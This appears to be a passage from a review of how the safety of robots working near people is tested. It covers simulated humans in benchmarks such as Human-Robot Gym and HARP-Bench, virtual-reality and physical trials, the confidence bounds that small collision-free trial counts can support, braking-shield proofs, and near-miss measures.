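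Assistive Gym and RCareWorld simulate caregiving, with people who are mostly still or make small movements. Such limited movement is more realistic for someone lying in bed than for a worker at a bench. *GenPHRI* (2026), a paper on generating such simulations automatically, notes that both platforms include human models and contact dynamics, but that each new scenario takes a lot of work because someone has to choose a posture, arrange the scene and define how the robot should touch the person.

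*Human-Robot Gym* focuses on people who move more. It has seven robot arms, a built-in braking shield and eight tasks: reaching, picking and placing, inspecting an object, lifting together, handing over in each direction, hammering and stacking. The researchers made 8 to 15 recordings specifically for each task, with the relevant objects in the scene.

In some tasks, the recorded person has to wait until the robot has done something. Looping a short clip would make the figure jump at the end of each loop, so *Human-Robot Gym* moves the replay time back and forth instead:

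$$t_A = t_I + \sum_{i} \upsilon_i \sin\big((t - t_I)\,\omega_i\big).$$

Here $t$ is the time since the episode began, $t_I$ is when the wait starts, and $t_A$ is the moment of the recording that the simulator shows. The amplitudes $\upsilon_i$ and frequencies $\omega_i$ are random. For example, if the wait starts at 4 seconds and there is one sine wave with an amplitude of 0.3 seconds and a frequency of 2 radians per second, the figure moves back and forth between its recorded poses at 3.7 and 4.3 seconds, at no more than 60% of the recorded speed.

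The published formula sets $t_A$ equal to $t$ once the robot has acted, so after a five-second wait the figure would skip about five seconds of the recording. Presumably the software actually resumes the recording where it paused.

During these idle phases, the figure waits for the robot but doesn't react to how the robot moves. If the arm swings towards the figure's face, the figure just keeps swaying gently.

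The evaluation covered six of the eight tasks and one of the seven robots. Policies solved the reaching and pick-and-place tasks. In pick-and-place, a policy that earned extra reward for imitating a hand-written expert reached nearly 100% success and outperformed the expert. Policies did less well at lifting an object together with the person and handing an object to the person. They did worst at stacking and taking an object from the person, neither of which they solved.

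The test of whether lifting policies overfit to their seven training recordings used five different splits of the nine recordings, with five training runs per split. The average reward on the held-out recordings was within the confidence interval for the training recordings, which suggests that overfitting didn't hurt performance. But the test didn't compare how often the shield braked, so it could have missed a policy becoming more dangerous around unfamiliar movements.

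Generating movements instead of recording them can add variety. For *HRIBench*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026; not the group behind the cup-carrying robot) used a language model to write scenarios and another model to generate the person's movements. Only 786 of the 2,000 results passed their checks. The benchmark has 13 tasks, in which the person instructs the robot, works with it or gets in its way.

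The best policies succeeded in 53% of episodes with an instructor, 50% with a collaborator and 10% with an intruder (apparently 3 of 30 episodes). The policies often continued with their original plan after the person had disrupted it. The intruder's movements follow the same schedule for every policy, which makes the comparison fair but leaves out intruders who step back when they see the arm coming.

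### Simulated people who react

In *HARP-Bench* (Zhou, Zong and colleagues, 2026), the timing of some human movements depends on the robot. For example, the person may pick up an object when the gripper gets near it. The benchmark has 37 tasks in which the person gives a cue, does part of the work, interrupts or does something unrelated nearby. Each policy gets 100 test episodes per task.

The table compares two hand-written experts with four learned policies. Both experts use the same grasps and motion planner, but only the full-state expert receives the person's pose and current activity. ACT and Diffusion Policy learn by imitation, while π0 and SmolVLA are vision-language-action models.

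| | Success | Episodes with a collision | Mean minimum distance | Time within 10 cm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-state expert | 99% | 0.0% | 15.8 cm | 5.7% |
| Expert without this information | 48% | 29.9% | 12.6 cm | 9.4% |
| ACT | 10% | 10.2% | 13.3 cm | 8.0% |
| Diffusion Policy | 9% | 17.4% | 12.0 cm | 9.5% |
| π0 | 19% | 20.7% | 9.5 cm | 8.8% |
| SmolVLA | 6% | 21.4% | 10.4 cm | 9.3% |

The comparison between the experts is the most informative because it shows how much collision avoidance depends on knowing what the person is doing. Without that information, a competent planner hit the person in nearly a third of episodes.

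Among the learned policies, π0 succeeded most often but collided twice as often as ACT. Zhou and colleagues conclude that success alone is a poor measure of behaviour around people. Collision rate alone is also a poor measure, because a robot that gets stuck far from the person will rarely hit anyone, and ACT failed in 90% of episodes.

A scripted trigger is still a limited kind of reaction, and Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their human figures don't continuously adapt to the robot. The mobile-robot simulator described in *Demonstrating DVS* (2025) has pedestrians with an adjustable avoidance radius, so the tester's choice of radius can strongly affect the result. If every pedestrian steps aside a metre before the robot arrives, even a robot that ignores people may have no collisions. Results at several radii, including zero, would help to separate the robot's caution from the pedestrians'.

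*A Physics-Consistent Benchmark for Contact-Rich Human–Robot Interaction in Assistive Care* (He, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) simulates bathing a person whose soft tissue deforms and whose joints move when the robot pushes. The researchers calibrated the simulated body by pressing a real robot arm against a care manikin. The force limits are 35 N for the person's arm and 21 N for the abdomen, which are 35% of published pain thresholds.

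He and colleagues tested a system that used a language model to choose among preset movements. It completed the task in 102 of 140 runs (72.9%). Only 79 runs (56.4%) were successful without touching the wrong region or using too much force, so more than a fifth of the apparent successes were unacceptable as care. However, their simulated person never pulls away, and agreement with a manikin is weaker evidence than agreement with a human body.

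### Virtual reality

In virtual reality, a real person can flinch, hesitate or lean in to look, and a collision with the simulated arm does no harm. It is too slow for training from scratch, but it is practical for testing, which needs far fewer episodes.

Testing in virtual reality has two main drawbacks. A headset and hand controllers don't capture the whole body, so software has to guess where an elbow is. *SymBridge* (2025) similarly argues that avatars driven by virtual reality prevent authentic interaction at the level of detailed poses, and proposes a platform that combines virtual and real environments. People also know that a virtual robot arm can't hurt them, so they may let it come closer than a real one or put a hand in its way out of curiosity.

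### Trials with a real robot

Liu and colleagues tested the cup-carrying policy on a TIAGo++, a two-armed robot on wheels. A motion-capture system supplied the person's pose. They had told the person to ignore the robot, and the person behaved differently in each of the 25 trials.

In trials by Liu and colleagues, the robot carried a cup of granulated sugar without spilling any in 24 of 25 trials (96%) and had no collisions. Sugar doesn't slosh like water, so the result probably overstates how well the robot would carry a drink. Even for sugar, the result is compatible with a true success rate of about 80% to 99%. The video of the trials runs at three times normal speed, so the robot moved more slowly than it appears to.

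The mean minimum distance was 0.185 m, with a spread of 0.021 m. If the spread is a standard deviation, the minimum distance in every trial was at least about 8 cm, because no value in a set of 25 can be more than 4.8 standard deviations from the mean. This bound would be more informative than the absence of collisions because it also rules out near misses.

Because the person ignored the robot, the trials provide no evidence about people who watch the arm, get nervous and change direction.

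The newer benchmarks also include physical trials, but these measure task success rather than safety. Zhou and colleagues trained policies in simulation and tested them on a real arm whose task was to empty a bin, with 30 trials per setting. When a person did part of the work, training with simulated people raised the number of successes from 4 to 10. If the training had no effect, a difference this large would arise by chance about one time in eight. When the person interrupted, the robot never succeeded. Zhou and colleagues didn't test the robot with a person doing unrelated work nearby, partly because their setup couldn't precisely measure the distance between person and robot.

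Liu and colleagues found a clearer improvement in the physical trials for *HRIBench*, where adding simulated training data raised the number of successes from 3 to 13 out of 30 across three tasks.

### What 25 clean trials can establish

Suppose a robot collides in a share $p$ of trials, and the trials are independent. The chance of $n$ trials without a collision is $(1-p)^n$. The highest rate compatible with a clean record at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

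$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

| Trials without a collision | Highest compatible collision rate |
|---|---|
| 25 | 11.3% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% |

The cup-carrying robot's record is therefore compatible with any collision rate from zero to one in nine trials. The true rate may well be low, but 25 trials can't distinguish a very safe robot from a mediocre one. For example, the cautious ReDSDF controller hit the simulated person in 2.7% of runs. A robot with that collision rate would get through 25 trials without a collision about half the time.

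Showing that the collision rate is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 trials without a collision, or about 4,700 if one occurs. At 30 seconds each, 3,000 trials take 25 hours, which is feasible in virtual reality with a group of volunteers. A laboratory could run the virtual trials first, then a shorter series with the real arm.

A rate per trial also doesn't account for how short the trials are. If each of the 25 trials lasted as long as a 500-step training episode in the reaching tasks, all 25 took about seven minutes. Having no collisions in seven minutes is compatible with a rate of up to 26 collisions per hour. Such evidence can't come close to showing that a system meets performance level d, which allows less than one dangerous failure per million hours.

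The calculation assumes independent trials, which is optimistic when the same person takes part repeatedly. In the ContactRL handovers by Mulkana and colleagues, the contact force stayed below 10 N in all 360 trials. If the trials were independent, the true rate of exceeding 10 N would be at most 0.8%. But the trials involved only 12 people, with an average of 30 each. If the correlation between trials with the same person were 0.1, the 360 trials would be worth only about

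$$\frac{360}{1 + 29 \times 0.1} \approx 92$$

independent ones, and the limit would rise to 3.2%.

The number of people matters more than the number of trials for detecting rare habits. If none of the 12 participants had a habit of always snatching an object from the gripper, up to 22% of the population could still have it. With one participant, the limit would be 95%, no matter how often that person repeated the task.

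### Counting collisions and proving safety

A proof avoids the sample-size problem. The braking shield's guarantee covers every movement within its stated limits, including movements no one has recorded. But the guarantee holds only if its assumptions are true and the shield's software has no errors.

A trial can reveal a broken assumption or a programming error, even one nobody thought of, if it occurs during the trial. If a loose cable drops one camera frame in a million, the proof doesn't apply to that frame, and 25 trials will almost certainly miss the fault.

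Evidence for a proof's assumptions often comes from counting how many test cases satisfy them. Pereira and Althoff found that their model of the human arm contained all 96 everyday movements in their test. By the same formula, up to 3.1% of such movements could still go outside the model. Not every movement outside the model would cause an accident, but the 3.1% figure limits how much confidence the proof can add.

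When a robot has a shield, physical trials are more useful for testing the assumptions than for counting collisions. Engineers can record the hand's top speed, the tracking error, the sensing delay and the braking time throughout every trial, and compare the largest values with those assumed in the proof. Averages aren't enough, because the longest stop in Schepp and colleagues' braking measurements took nearly three times as long as the average one.

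Researchers can also deliberately break the shield's assumptions. A padded dummy arm on a motorised rail could approach the robot at 2, 3 or 4 m/s thousands of times without endangering anyone. This would show how badly the shield fails outside its limits, which the proof doesn't cover and which would be unethical to test on volunteers.

### Near misses, comfort and other measures

Studies most often measure collisions and task success, and some also measure the minimum distance between the person and the robot. Studies that permit contact measure its force or energy. Studies of braking shields count how often the shield intervenes, because it should already prevent collisions with a moving robot arm. Researchers usually measure how long the robot takes to finish its task, but a robot can finish quickly by making the person wait.

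Near misses get less attention than collisions, even though comparing two controllers by their near misses can take far fewer trials. Suppose one controller collides in 0.1% of trials and the other in 0.2%. Detecting the difference with 80% probability takes about 23,500 trials of each. If they have near misses in 10% and 20% of trials, about 200 trials of each are enough.

This works only if near misses are a good guide to collisions, which the *HARP-Bench* results only partly support. The full-state expert spent the least time within 10 cm of the person and had the fewest collisions. But the expert without information about the person collided far more often than Diffusion Policy, even though both spent almost the same share of time that close. A distance threshold doesn't account for speed. A 10 cm gap leaves one second before contact if it closes at 0.1 m/s, but only 0.05 seconds at 2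 m/s. The time left before contact might be a better measure.

Researchers don't agree on what a near miss is. Zhou and colleagues use 10 cm, which they describe as their own convention, not a distance from a safety standard. *Probing Collision Grounding in Vision-Language Models for Safe Human–Robot Collaboration* (Wang, Xu and Huang, 2026) counts an approach within 1.5 m that doesn't lead to contact. That threshold may suit the mobile robot in their simulations, but someone working beside a robot arm would always be within it.

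Wang and colleagues also tested whether vision-language models can recognise collisions and near misses in short clips, which could save researchers from labelling hours of video. The best model score on either task was 56% on a measure that combines missed events and false alarms, while a human expert reached 74%. With all camera views, the expert raised a false alarm on 22% of near misses, and two of the three models did so more than three times as often. Newer models may do better, but simulators and motion capture already provide distances directly.

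Comfort is harder to measure than collisions, and tests often leave it out. An arm that always stops 5 cm from a person's face could avoid every collision, but most people would refuse to work beside it. Zhou and colleagues state that their measures don't cover comfort or whether the robot waits at the right moments.

In physical trials, researchers could ask participants how they felt. They could also use the motion-capture data to count how often people pull a hand back when the arm approaches, though they would have to let participants pay attention to the robot.
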